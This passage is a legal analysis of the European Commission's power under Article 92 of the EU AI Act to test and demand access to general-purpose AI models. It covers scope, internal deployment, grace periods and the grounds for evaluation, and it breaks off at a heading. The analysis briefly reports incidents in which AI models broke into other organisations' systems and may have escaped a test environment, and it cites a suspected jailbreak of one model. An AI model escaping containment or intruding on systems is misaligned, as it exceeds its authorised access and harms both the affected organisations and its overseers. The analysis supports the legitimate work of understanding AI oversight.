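# The European Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

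## The EU rules on general-purpose AI models and who enforces them

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission test general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, instead of relying on what their makers report. The Commission can run the tests itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require the maker to provide access to the model through a software interface or deeper technical means, including source code. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

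The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that screens job applications, and its requirements for a system depend on how the system is used. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which developers use to build such systems. The duties in that chapter apply to a model regardless of how it is later used, according to the European Commission's March 2025 questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. Article 92 is one of the provisions for enforcing Chapter V.

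### Models, providers and systemic risk

Under Article 3, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Generality is hard to measure, so in practice size is used as a proxy. A recital of the Act treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and has learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. The Commission has since added a criterion based on computation, 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). A model that produces only images or only audio can still qualify if it is flexible enough.

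The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or for payment. A provider can be based anywhere, so a Californian company that sells European customers access to its model is a provider on the same terms as a company in Paris.

Providers of some models have extra duties because those models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This risk is specific to models with "high-impact" capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The set of models covered therefore changes as the technology advances. A systemic risk can spread at scale through the products built on these models, and it significantly affects the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's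 examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and an autonomous model that escapes human control.

Article 51 sets out two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. One is to have high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that a model has them when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need a little over 300 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running without interruption would need about twelve days. In March 2025 the Commission, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

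A provider whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under Article 52, the provider must still notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, they can learn this before training ends.

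The Commission can also add a model to the class by designation, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning from its scientific advisers, if it decides that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include test results, the number of users and the tools the model can access. Designation can therefore cover a model below the 10^25 threshold, which matters because training computation is only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

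A fixed number does not quite fit a definition that follows the state of the art, so the legislators required the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. It does this through a delegated act, a piece of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission says on its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* that the threshold is under review.

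### What providers must do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests showed, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and makes its parameters public is exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk.

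Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from development through to use, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

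The Act uses the word "evaluation" in two ways. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its own model. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate the model, either directly or through experts it appoints, by testing it to check the provider's account.

### Who enforces the rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V. National authorities oversee many AI systems and can ask the Commission to act against a model's provider, but they cannot use Article 92 themselves. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models day to day. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, gives advice and coordinates between those states. The AI Office must consult the Board before an evaluation but does not need its consent. The Commission appointed the 60 independent experts of the scientific panel in June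 2026. They advise on general-purpose models and can issue a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk.

Article 92 names the AI Office in some paragraphs and the Commission in others. In paragraph 1, the AI Office may conduct evaluations. In paragraphs 2 and 3, the Commission appoints experts and requests access. In paragraph 7, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue, a formal exchange with the provider, before any request for access.

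The switch between "AI Office" and "Commission" has no legal consequence. Article 3 defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and provides that every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Office has no separate legal existence, so when its staff prepare a decision requiring access, the decision is the Commission's. The Act seems, roughly, to name the Office where the work is technical or conversational and the Commission where somebody has to adopt a formal act. The Commission did not keep to this pattern in its detailed rules on evaluations, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (2026), where the first recital attributes even the paragraph 1 power to "the Commission".

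The Commission has four main powers over providers:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and answers, but not access to the model.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model and demand the access it needs to do so.
- Under Article 93 it can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101 it can fine the provider, including for refusing access, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

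*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three powers as graduated and designed to escalate in sequence. That is right for ordinary compliance cases, in which the Commission may evaluate a model only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It fits investigations of systemic risk less well, because Article 92 sets no such condition for them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, reads Article 101 as a free-standing power to impose fines, which the Commission can use without first completing the sequence.

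### Which texts bind

The Act ranks highest. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it, and as a regulation it applies directly in every member state.

The Commission adopted the Implementing Regulation on 20 July 2026, using powers given to it by Articles 92 and 101 of the Act, after a committee of member-state representatives had delivered its opinion. The Regulation is as binding on providers as the Act, but it can only fill in the Act's detail and cannot add to the Commission's powers. Article 92 mentions APIs (interfaces through which software sends a model inputs and receives its outputs), "further appropriate technical means and tools", and source code. The Implementing Regulation also lists model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and the infrastructure that hosts it. A provider unwilling to expose its weights could therefore argue that the Commission had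 gone beyond the Act. The Commission would presumably reply that "further appropriate technical means and tools" includes weights, and the breadth of that phrase favours the Commission.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how it interprets the Act, including who counts as a provider and how to contest the 10^25 presumption. They do not bind providers or courts. A provider that ignores them takes a risk, because only the Commission enforces Chapter V, but it can still argue in court that the Commission has misread the law.

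The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is voluntary. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly a thousand stakeholders took part. A provider that signs can use the Code to show how it meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55, but signing does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. It can no longer approve the Code by implementing act, which would have given the Code general validity across the EU. The European Parliament and the Council removed that option in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, on the ground that codes of practice have limited legal effect. Older descriptions, including the Commission's own from March 2025, mention the option because they predate the change.

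The Omnibus otherwise barely changes the rules on models. It postpones the main duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but leaves Articles 51 to 55, 88 to 94 and 101 as they were. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) likewise concluded that it does not affect the enforcement powers that began on 2 August.

It does change the AI Office's workload by giving the Office exclusive charge of many AI systems whose provider also develops the underlying model, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office has some powers that Article 92 does not give it, such as entering business premises in the EU and copying records. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model can therefore be subject to two sets of the Office's powers, one for the chatbot and one for the model.

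It is unclear whether the Office has enough staff for this. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small and cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus added a requirement that the Office receive adequate resources, but this does not override the EU's budgetary procedure, so the funding still depends on annual negotiations.

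### The timetable

The duties came a year before the means of enforcing them.

| Date | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act entered into force |
| July 2025 | The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines appeared |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus entered into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers under Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 began to apply |
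| 10 August 2026 | The Implementing Regulation entered into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

The date for the Omnibus comes from the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Implementing Regulation took effect on the twentieth day after its publication on 21 July, so for eight days in August the Commission held the power to evaluate models without its own detailed rules for using it.

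Between August 2025 and August 2026, the duties already applied to providers, but the Commission could not compel access to a model or fine anyone under Article 101. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and discussed compliance with them. A model that reached the EU market before August 2025 generally has until August 2027 to comply, even though the Commission's powers are now in force.

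## Which models the power reaches

The Commission can use Article 92 only on general-purpose AI models, and a provider's duties for such a model begin when it places the model on the EU market. Whether the Commission can demand access to a particular model therefore depends mostly on what counts as "placing on the market" and on how much of a company's work before that point the Act exempts.

### Placing on the market

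Article 3 defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a model on the EU market. Making a model available means supplying it, paid or free, for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. A provider can therefore place a given model on the market only once.

The Commission reads "supply" broadly, so a customer does not have to receive the model itself. The examples in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a download from a public repository, access through an API or a cloud service, and a chatbot on a website. The last example is a company's own use of a model for internal processes, if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. Much of the argument about unreleased models concerns that example.

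AI systems, the finished products, can also come under the Act when a provider "puts them into service", which means supplying them for first use, including for the provider's own use in the EU. The Act has no equivalent for models. An in-house tool can therefore come under the Act more easily than the model inside it, at least on the wording of the articles.

The power covers only general-purpose models, and a large amount of training compute is not enough to make a model general-purpose. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations exceeds the Commission's indicative criterion of 10^23, but the Commission does not count it as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

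### The research exclusion

Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, however capable they are. Article 2(8) adds that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

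The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, has a narrower version. It excludes models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that also has another use loses the exclusion, such as one that a company is testing for launch while its engineers already use it every day. If the wording did not include "sole", the company could argue that the exclusion still applies.

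Recitals do not bind the way articles do. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites EU Court of Justice rulings that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot override it. The Commission can use "sole" as evidence of what the legislators meant, and a provider can answer that the legislators left the word out of the article.

### Released models and their unreleased versions

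The Commission's power clearly covers released models. A company that offers a general-purpose model to customers in the EU is its provider, and the Commission can evaluate the model. The only thing that may be unclear is who the provider is when several organisations develop a model together. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

Companies also keep unreleased versions of their released models, such as early checkpoints or variants without safeguards. The European Commission treats these versions and the released one as the same model. In its view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives the model its general abilities, and includes everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release. By that definition, an unreleased version is part of a model already on the market, so the exclusion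 for models "before" they are placed on the market does not apply to it.

This reading is reasonable, but the articles do not require it. According to recital 97, models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Commission relies on that sentence when it discusses changes made by other companies, but a provider could point out that the sentence is not limited to those changes. The Commission also mentions distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, as one reason why the boundaries of a model are hard to draw. It does not say whether a distilled model with its own pre-training run counts as the same model as the larger one.

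A fresh pre-training run seems to start a new model. If so, the Commission's power over an unreleased model can depend on which run produced its weights. Outsiders usually cannot tell which run that was, so the Commission might have to find out through an information request before it could justify a demand for access.

### The grace period for older models

Article 111(3) sets the August 2027 deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission applies this deadline to the whole life of those models. If a company first sold a model in the EU in May 2025 and released an improved version from the same pre-training run in late 2026, the new version would share the 2027 deadline under the Commission's definition of a model. This broad definition helps providers with the deadline, but works against them when they want to keep unreleased versions outside the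 Commission's evaluation power. A company that relies on the definition for the grace period will find it harder to reject it later.

The Commission has also limited what it expects of these providers by 2027. They do not have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data where this is impossible, where information about the training data is missing, or where recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must use their copyright policy and training summary to disclose and justify such gaps.

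It is less clear whether the grace period suspends Article 92. Article 111(3) postpones the provider's compliance with "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" and does not mention the Commission's powers. Before those obligations apply, the Commission would have little compliance to check, but it could still have reason to evaluate a model for systemic risk. A provider might argue that giving access is itself one of the postponed obligations. On that reading, the Commission could not compel access to even a dangerous older model until August 2027, which the legislators seem unlikely to have intended.

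### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use their models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did. Internal uses range from help with legal or personnel work to designing and training the next model.

Under recital 97, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use does not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil gives clients the same reading in *Are you a GPAI model provider*.

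A model that summarises the company's own meeting notes falls outside the Commission's power. One that ranks job applicants in the EU falls within it because it affects their rights, and one that screens every message sent to a public chatbot probably does too, because the service depends on it. A model that writes the company's code or helps to train its successor is much harder to place. The company could argue that such a model is not essential because its engineers would manage without it, only more slowly, and the Act does not define "essential".

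The recital's next sentence says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Read literally, this removes the internal-use exception for the most capable models, which companies have the most reason to keep for themselves. But "relevant" could mean only the obligations that already apply, and the recital then repeats the research exclusion. The Commission's guidelines do not resolve the question, because their example of internal use does not treat models with systemic risk separately.

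The Commission's example also does not follow automatically from the recital. The recital describes when duties do not apply, but the Commission uses it to describe when a company places a model on the market. If staff in California run a model on a server in California, it is not obvious that anyone has supplied the model on the EU market, even if their work is essential to a product that Europeans buy.

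Pistillo tries two ways to close this gap. One is to read "commercial activity" broadly. Under other EU product rules, the term means activity in a business context, and the EU deforestation regulation includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. A company that makes a model available to its own staff could then count as placing it on the market. Pistillo accepts that this reading stretches the term's ordinary meaning and would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

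The other argument is more convincing. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Most serious internal uses involve a system, because a model does little until somebody connects it to tools and data. If a company gives its staff in the EU a coding agent built on its own model, it has put a system into service in the EU, and the model counts as placed on the market. The argument is weaker if all the company's staff are outside the EU. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how the words "in the Union" will apply.

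Pistillo also objects that if internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them were exempt, the Act would cover in-house tools based on weaker, narrower models but not those based on the strongest. The objection has some force, though he acknowledges that this outcome might fit a law that sets lighter duties for general-purpose models than for systems.

A company might instead claim that its internal model does scientific research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company builds specifically for scientific research and development and uses for nothing else. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. He bases the distinction on the definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which limits scientific research to work done in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a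 substance a year. The closest equivalents in AI would be small experimental models, such as those that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the fault. A model that improves the company's training process would be product-oriented.

The analogy is only suggestive. Pistillo points out that scientific research can be enormous in scale, for example at the Large Hadron Collider. EU data protection law also counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. If a court preferred that definition, it would exempt more of AI companies' internal work.

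### Models sold elsewhere or withdrawn from the EU

A provider that sells a model only outside the EU has not placed it on the EU market, so the Commission cannot evaluate the model under Article 92, even if it is dangerous. This can change if a customer brings the model into the EU. Suppose an American developer sells a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into an app and launches that app in Spain. The Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market at the launch, with the American developer as its provider.

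The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the Brazilian company becomes the provider. Weil advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to write the exclusion into their contracts. The guidelines do not explain whether a contract term is enough if the developer does nothing to enforce it. It is also unclear how much the Commission could learn from the Brazilian company, which would have no weights to hand over if it used the model only through an API.

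Article 2(1)(c) also extends the Act to foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but it does not mention models. If a foreign company's internal system sends research results to colleagues in Paris, the system might fall under the Act, but that alone would not place the underlying model on the EU market.

Neither the Act nor the guidelines directly address a general-purpose model that its provider has withdrawn from the EU. Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Because placing on the market means the *first* making available, a later withdrawal cannot undo it. The Commission also regards a model as the same model throughout its development, availability and use. Both points suggest that the power continues, at least for checking whether the provider complied while the model was on the market. But a model that nobody in the EU can use poses less risk there,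 and a provider could argue that its continuing duties ended when it stopped supplying the model. That argument is weaker if customers still hold copies or the provider keeps using the model internally.

Anthropic halted access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which shows how suddenly a model can become unavailable. Euronews' *'Wake-up call'* (2026), published on 13 June, reports that Anthropic believed the US government had become aware of a possible way to jailbreak Fable 5, meaning to get around its safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the suspected weakness and the government's knowledge of it prompted the halt, not the AI Act. The Commission's power to demand access would not begin for another seven weeks.

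The halt alone would not have ended the Commission's power to evaluate the models. If Anthropic had already supplied them to customers in the EU, it had placed them on the market, and their status was that of withdrawn models. The Commission has a much weaker claim to examine a model that a company never launches in the EU, even though that model is just as unavailable to Europeans.

### Providers without an EU office and open-weight models

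Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative is a person or company that accepts a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations and procedures under the Act, so the Commission has someone in the EU to deal with. The model will normally stay on the provider's servers, so a useful evaluation still needs the provider's cooperation. A provider that fails to appoint a representative is still covered, because its duties follow from placing the model on the market.

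Open-weight models have weights that anyone can download. The European Commission considers that a developer places such a model on the market when it first uploads the model to a public repository for download in the EU. The developer, not the repository's host, is the provider. This applies even if the download is free, but the supply must be part of a commercial activity. That condition may exclude some academic work. When the Commission chose its reference examples for the 10^23 criterion, it dropped models that universities and research nonprofits had trained purely for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

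Models covered by the open-source exemption are still subject to Article 92. For a model without systemic risk, the exemption removes the documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, so the Commission may have no contact in the EU for a foreign developer. Many "open" licences do not qualify, including those that allow only non-commercial use or require a further licence above a certain number of users.

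The Commission can download the released version of an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. A formal demand for access would matter mainly for what the developer has kept back, such as unreleased versions.

Other companies can modify published weights, and the Commission has to know whom to approach about the modified model. As an indicative rule, it treats a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training computation, and that model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level.

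### The dispute of autumn 2026

These definitions became a practical problem in October 2026, when the AI Office was looking into incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), lawyers say the research exemption puts testing outside the Act.

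Their conclusion needs three premises:

1. *The Act regulates only models on the EU market.* IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the professional association for privacy and AI governance, takes this view, and recital 97 supports it. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk fits less well, because it can fall due before training ends. The European Commission even expects a provider to estimate the training computation before pre-training starts. The Act therefore imposes at least one duty while a model is still in development.
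2. *Articles 3(63) and 2(8) exclude models and testing before release.* They do, with one qualification. Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3 defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An accidental escape is hardly that, since nobody planned it as a test. A test that deliberately gave an agent access to the open internet would come closer.
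3. *The models in question were not yet on the market.* This depends on facts about each model. OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes, gives an internal-only research model the broadest confirmed role in the OpenAI incident. That sounds like a model within the exclusion. But if it shared a pre-training run with a released model, the Commission would regard it as already on the market. If staff were also using it for ordinary work, research was not its sole purpose.

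Andrš takes the opposing view that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. Pistillo had already reached a similar conclusion about internal deployment, and the Commission's guidelines supply much of the material. The case for the Commission's power also rests on three premises:

1. *Internal use can place a model on the market.* The support for this comes from a recital and from guidelines that do not bind a court. Pistillo's argument about models built into internal systems strengthens it, but only where the company uses the system in the EU.
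2. *AI companies use unreleased models in ways that count.* This is plausible where a model supports a public service or makes decisions about people in the EU. It helps less with the incidents themselves, because running a model in a test is not the same as relying on it to serve customers. Pistillo himself places research and testing before any deployment, internal or external, outside the Act.
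3. *A provider's duties run through the whole life of a model.* Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate risks that arise during development, and the Commission counts development from the start of pre-training. But this presupposes that the Act covers the model. A duty that lasts for a covered model's whole life cannot show that a model which never reached the market is covered.

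The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The lawyers' argument is stronger for a new model that a company has only tested, while the Commission's is stronger for an unreleased version of a model already on sale in the EU, provided that the courts accept its broad view of what counts as one model. The answer is less clear for a new model in heavy internal use, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

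The Commission may be able to ask how a company contains its models during tests even if Article 92 does not cover unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic also have released models, and their duties for those models extend to risks from development. But the Commission could demand access to an unreleased model only if Article 92 covered that model itself.

### Evaluation before release

When the enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". This partly matches the Commission's own position. In its guidelines, the Commission warns that providers that do not follow the Code of Practice may receive more requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which it defines as beginning long before release. Stan's statement is most accurate for a new version of a model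 that is already on the market.

Because of the research exclusion, the Act's text does not clearly support the claim for a model's first release. The Act also does not require the EU to approve general-purpose models before launch, though the claim could suggest that it does. A provider can release a model without waiting for the Commission's tests. Before a first release, the Commission relies mainly on the provider's notification, the reports that signatories of the Code must send it, and what its guidelines call "close informal cooperation" during training.

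## When the Commission may start an evaluation

The Commission can evaluate a model covered by its powers only on one of the two grounds in Article 92(1). If the information it has gathered under Article 91 "is insufficient", it can evaluate the model to check whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only if the model is one with systemic risk.

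Neither ground mentions a suspected infringement. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can also use its powers before it opens proceedings to fine a provider, so an evaluation does not imply that the Commission is accusing the provider of an infringement.

### How an evaluation differs from other checks

According to Recital 114, providers should carry out the evaluations required by Article 55, especially before they first place a model on the market, and they can use their own staff or independent outsiders. A laboratory hired by a provider is therefore still doing the provider's testing. In an evaluation under Article 92, the Commission decides what to test and who tests it.

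Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they follow a code of practice they have signed. The Office needs no special ground to monitor providers, but Article 89 does not mention access to a model. The article also gives companies that build AI systems on a model the right to complain about its provider. A complaint must give the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons the complainant thinks the provider infringed them. It cannot be anonymous, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), though reports made through a separate whistleblower tool can be. A complaint may lead the Commission to ask questions, but it is not a ground for an evaluation.

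The law is less clear when the AI Office tests a model through an ordinary subscription. Article 92(1) sets conditions for conducting evaluations, not just for demanding access, so on a strict reading even these tests would require one of the listed grounds and consultation of the Board. The Commission would probably call these tests monitoring rather than evaluation, and a provider would struggle to show that the tests had harmed it.

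In practice, most contact between the Commission and providers is informal. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. This is the Commission's policy, and the Act does not require it to try informal dialogue first.

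### Information requests

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. In its request, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

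The Act sets no minimum time for an answer. Under the Implementing Regulation, the period starts on the next working day, and a provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission then considers whether a delay would harm its investigation.

Christoph reports a lower maximum fine, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that fail to comply with an information request or deny access to a model. But Article 101 has no lower tier for these violations, so the general maximum of 3 percent or €15 million applies. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

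Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider how its model responds to a particular attack, but it does not let the Commission try the attack itself.

### Checking compliance

The compliance ground covers every general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission could repeat the tests described in the technical documentation to check the results. The ground is probably more useful for models with systemic risk, because their providers have safety and security duties that are hard to check from documents alone.

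The condition is that the information "gathered pursuant to Article 91" is insufficient, so the Commission must have used Article 91 first. Read literally, this excludes what it learned in an informal dialogue or from reports that a provider sent under the Code of Practice. If a provider gives a poor answer in a meeting, the Commission should therefore repeat the question in a formal request. This takes little effort, and skipping it would give the provider an easy argument in court, although the Commission could reply that a request is pointless when it already knows that the provider has nothing more to say.

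Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation defines "insufficient". The word clearly covers cases where a provider does not reply or answers only half the questions. It is less clear whether it covers a full and honest answer that does not resolve the Commission's question. For example, a provider might hand over all its test reports, which show that its model refuses to write malware, but the Commission might doubt that the tests were demanding enough. "Insufficient" describes the information, not the provider's conduct, so the wording allows the Commission to evaluate even a cooperative provider's model.

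The Commission's case for an evaluation is much stronger if it can name a specific question that the provider's documents leave open. It will need to identify such a question anyway, because it has to state its reasons when it requests access. If it says only that it would like to see for itself, the provider could fairly object that documents never fully prove how a model behaves, so by that reasoning the Commission could call any answer insufficient and the condition would mean nothing.

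The Commission itself decides whether the information is insufficient, and the EU courts can review that decision afterwards, though they are unlikely to redo the technical assessment. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that regulators have some latitude when a measure depends on a complex assessment of evidence that a court could not make better in hindsight. The paper, which AI Office staff and outside researchers wrote in a personal capacity, cites the 1991 *TU München* judgment, in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission "must have a power of appraisal" in technically complex procedures.

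The Commission nevertheless lost that case, which concerned import duty on an electron microscope, because it had not followed a fair procedure. A provider that challenges a finding of insufficiency will likewise do better to attack how the Commission reached that finding, for example by showing that it overlooked a document that answered the question.

### Investigating systemic risks

Article 92 allows investigations of systemic risks "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel". The words "in particular" introduce an example, so no alert is required. The Commission could start an evaluation after a serious incident, a published study or its own monitoring. The AI Office can also investigate possible infringements on its own initiative, according to Recital 162. Christoph's summary mentions only insufficient information and qualified alerts, which makes the power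 sound narrower than it is.

It is open to argument whether the Commission can go straight to an evaluation without requesting information. Several parts of the Act suggest that it can:

- The legislators made insufficient information a condition of compliance checks and left it out of the systemic-risk ground in the next line. It is hard to read that as an oversight.
- Article 91 allows the Commission to request information in order to assess compliance. It does not mention investigating a risk that may exist even though the provider has done everything the Act requires.
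- Under *Article 93*, the Commission can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A compulsory information request would add another delay before it could act on an urgent danger.

*Recital 164* also lists information requests, evaluations and measures as ways to investigate infringements, without saying that one must come before another.

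The main argument for requiring a request is the risk of abuse. Almost any doubt about compliance with Article 55 can be presented as a systemic risk. Poor security, for instance, breaches the provider's duties and could also let criminals steal a dangerous model. If the Commission could choose the systemic-risk ground freely, the condition on compliance checks would rarely protect the providers of the largest models. Reading the powers as escalating in sequence, as Christoph does, would avoid this.

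The wording still favours the Commission, and the legislators may have deliberately given less protection to providers of riskier models. The more serious limit on skipping the request is proportionality, which binds all EU action. As Mougan and colleagues explain, a measure is necessary only if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. Demanding access to a model just to learn which tests the provider ran before release would be excessive, because the Commission could find out by letter. But a letter would be much less effective than trying a new attack to see whether the model's safeguards withstand it.

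Mougan and colleagues also suggest starting with cheap, unintrusive tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or point to a higher risk. They are writing about tests by providers, but the same approach would make sense for the Commission. The Commission does not have to send a letter if the reply could not answer its question, though it would be wise to record why it did not send one.

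### Qualified alerts

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk.

An alert about classification mainly helps the Commission find models it has missed. Recital 113 mentions models whose status was unknown or whose providers failed to notify the Commission. The Commission can then designate the model, which also lets it use the systemic-risk ground. Article 92 itself refers only to alerts about a concrete risk.

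Under Article 90, the panel can warn of a concrete risk from any general-purpose model, but the systemic-risk ground for an evaluation covers only models with systemic risk. If the panel warned that a fairly small model was unusually good at designing toxins, Article 90 would let the Commission use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". The safer reading is that the Commission must still meet the conditions of each power it uses, though the phrase could also be read as an additional ground for an evaluation. On the safer reading, the Commission would have to designate the model as one with systemic risk before evaluating it, or request information and rely on the compliance ground if the answer was insufficient.

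*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to support an alert. With 60 members, that means 31, however many vote. The panel's rules of procedure can provide for a silence procedure, which would make 31 easier to reach by counting members who do not object as agreeing.

The alert must name a contact point at the provider, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. It should also include any other information the panel considers relevant. Members can begin preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office.

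The panel will probably have difficulty getting evidence, because it cannot itself demand documents. If at least a third of the members agree (20 of the 60), the rapporteur, who is the member leading a task, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request information. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task see the answer, so most members would vote on an alert without having read the documents behind it.

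Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office again has two weeks to decide whether to use one or more of the powers in Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. The deadline applies only to the decision, so an evaluation can take much longer.

The AI Office does not have to evaluate a model after an alert, although *Recital 163* refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". It could send an information request instead, or do nothing. It must give reasons when it refuses to request information for the panel, but the rules do not expressly require reasons when it closes an alert. If it acts, the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures.

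### The AI Board and the structured dialogue

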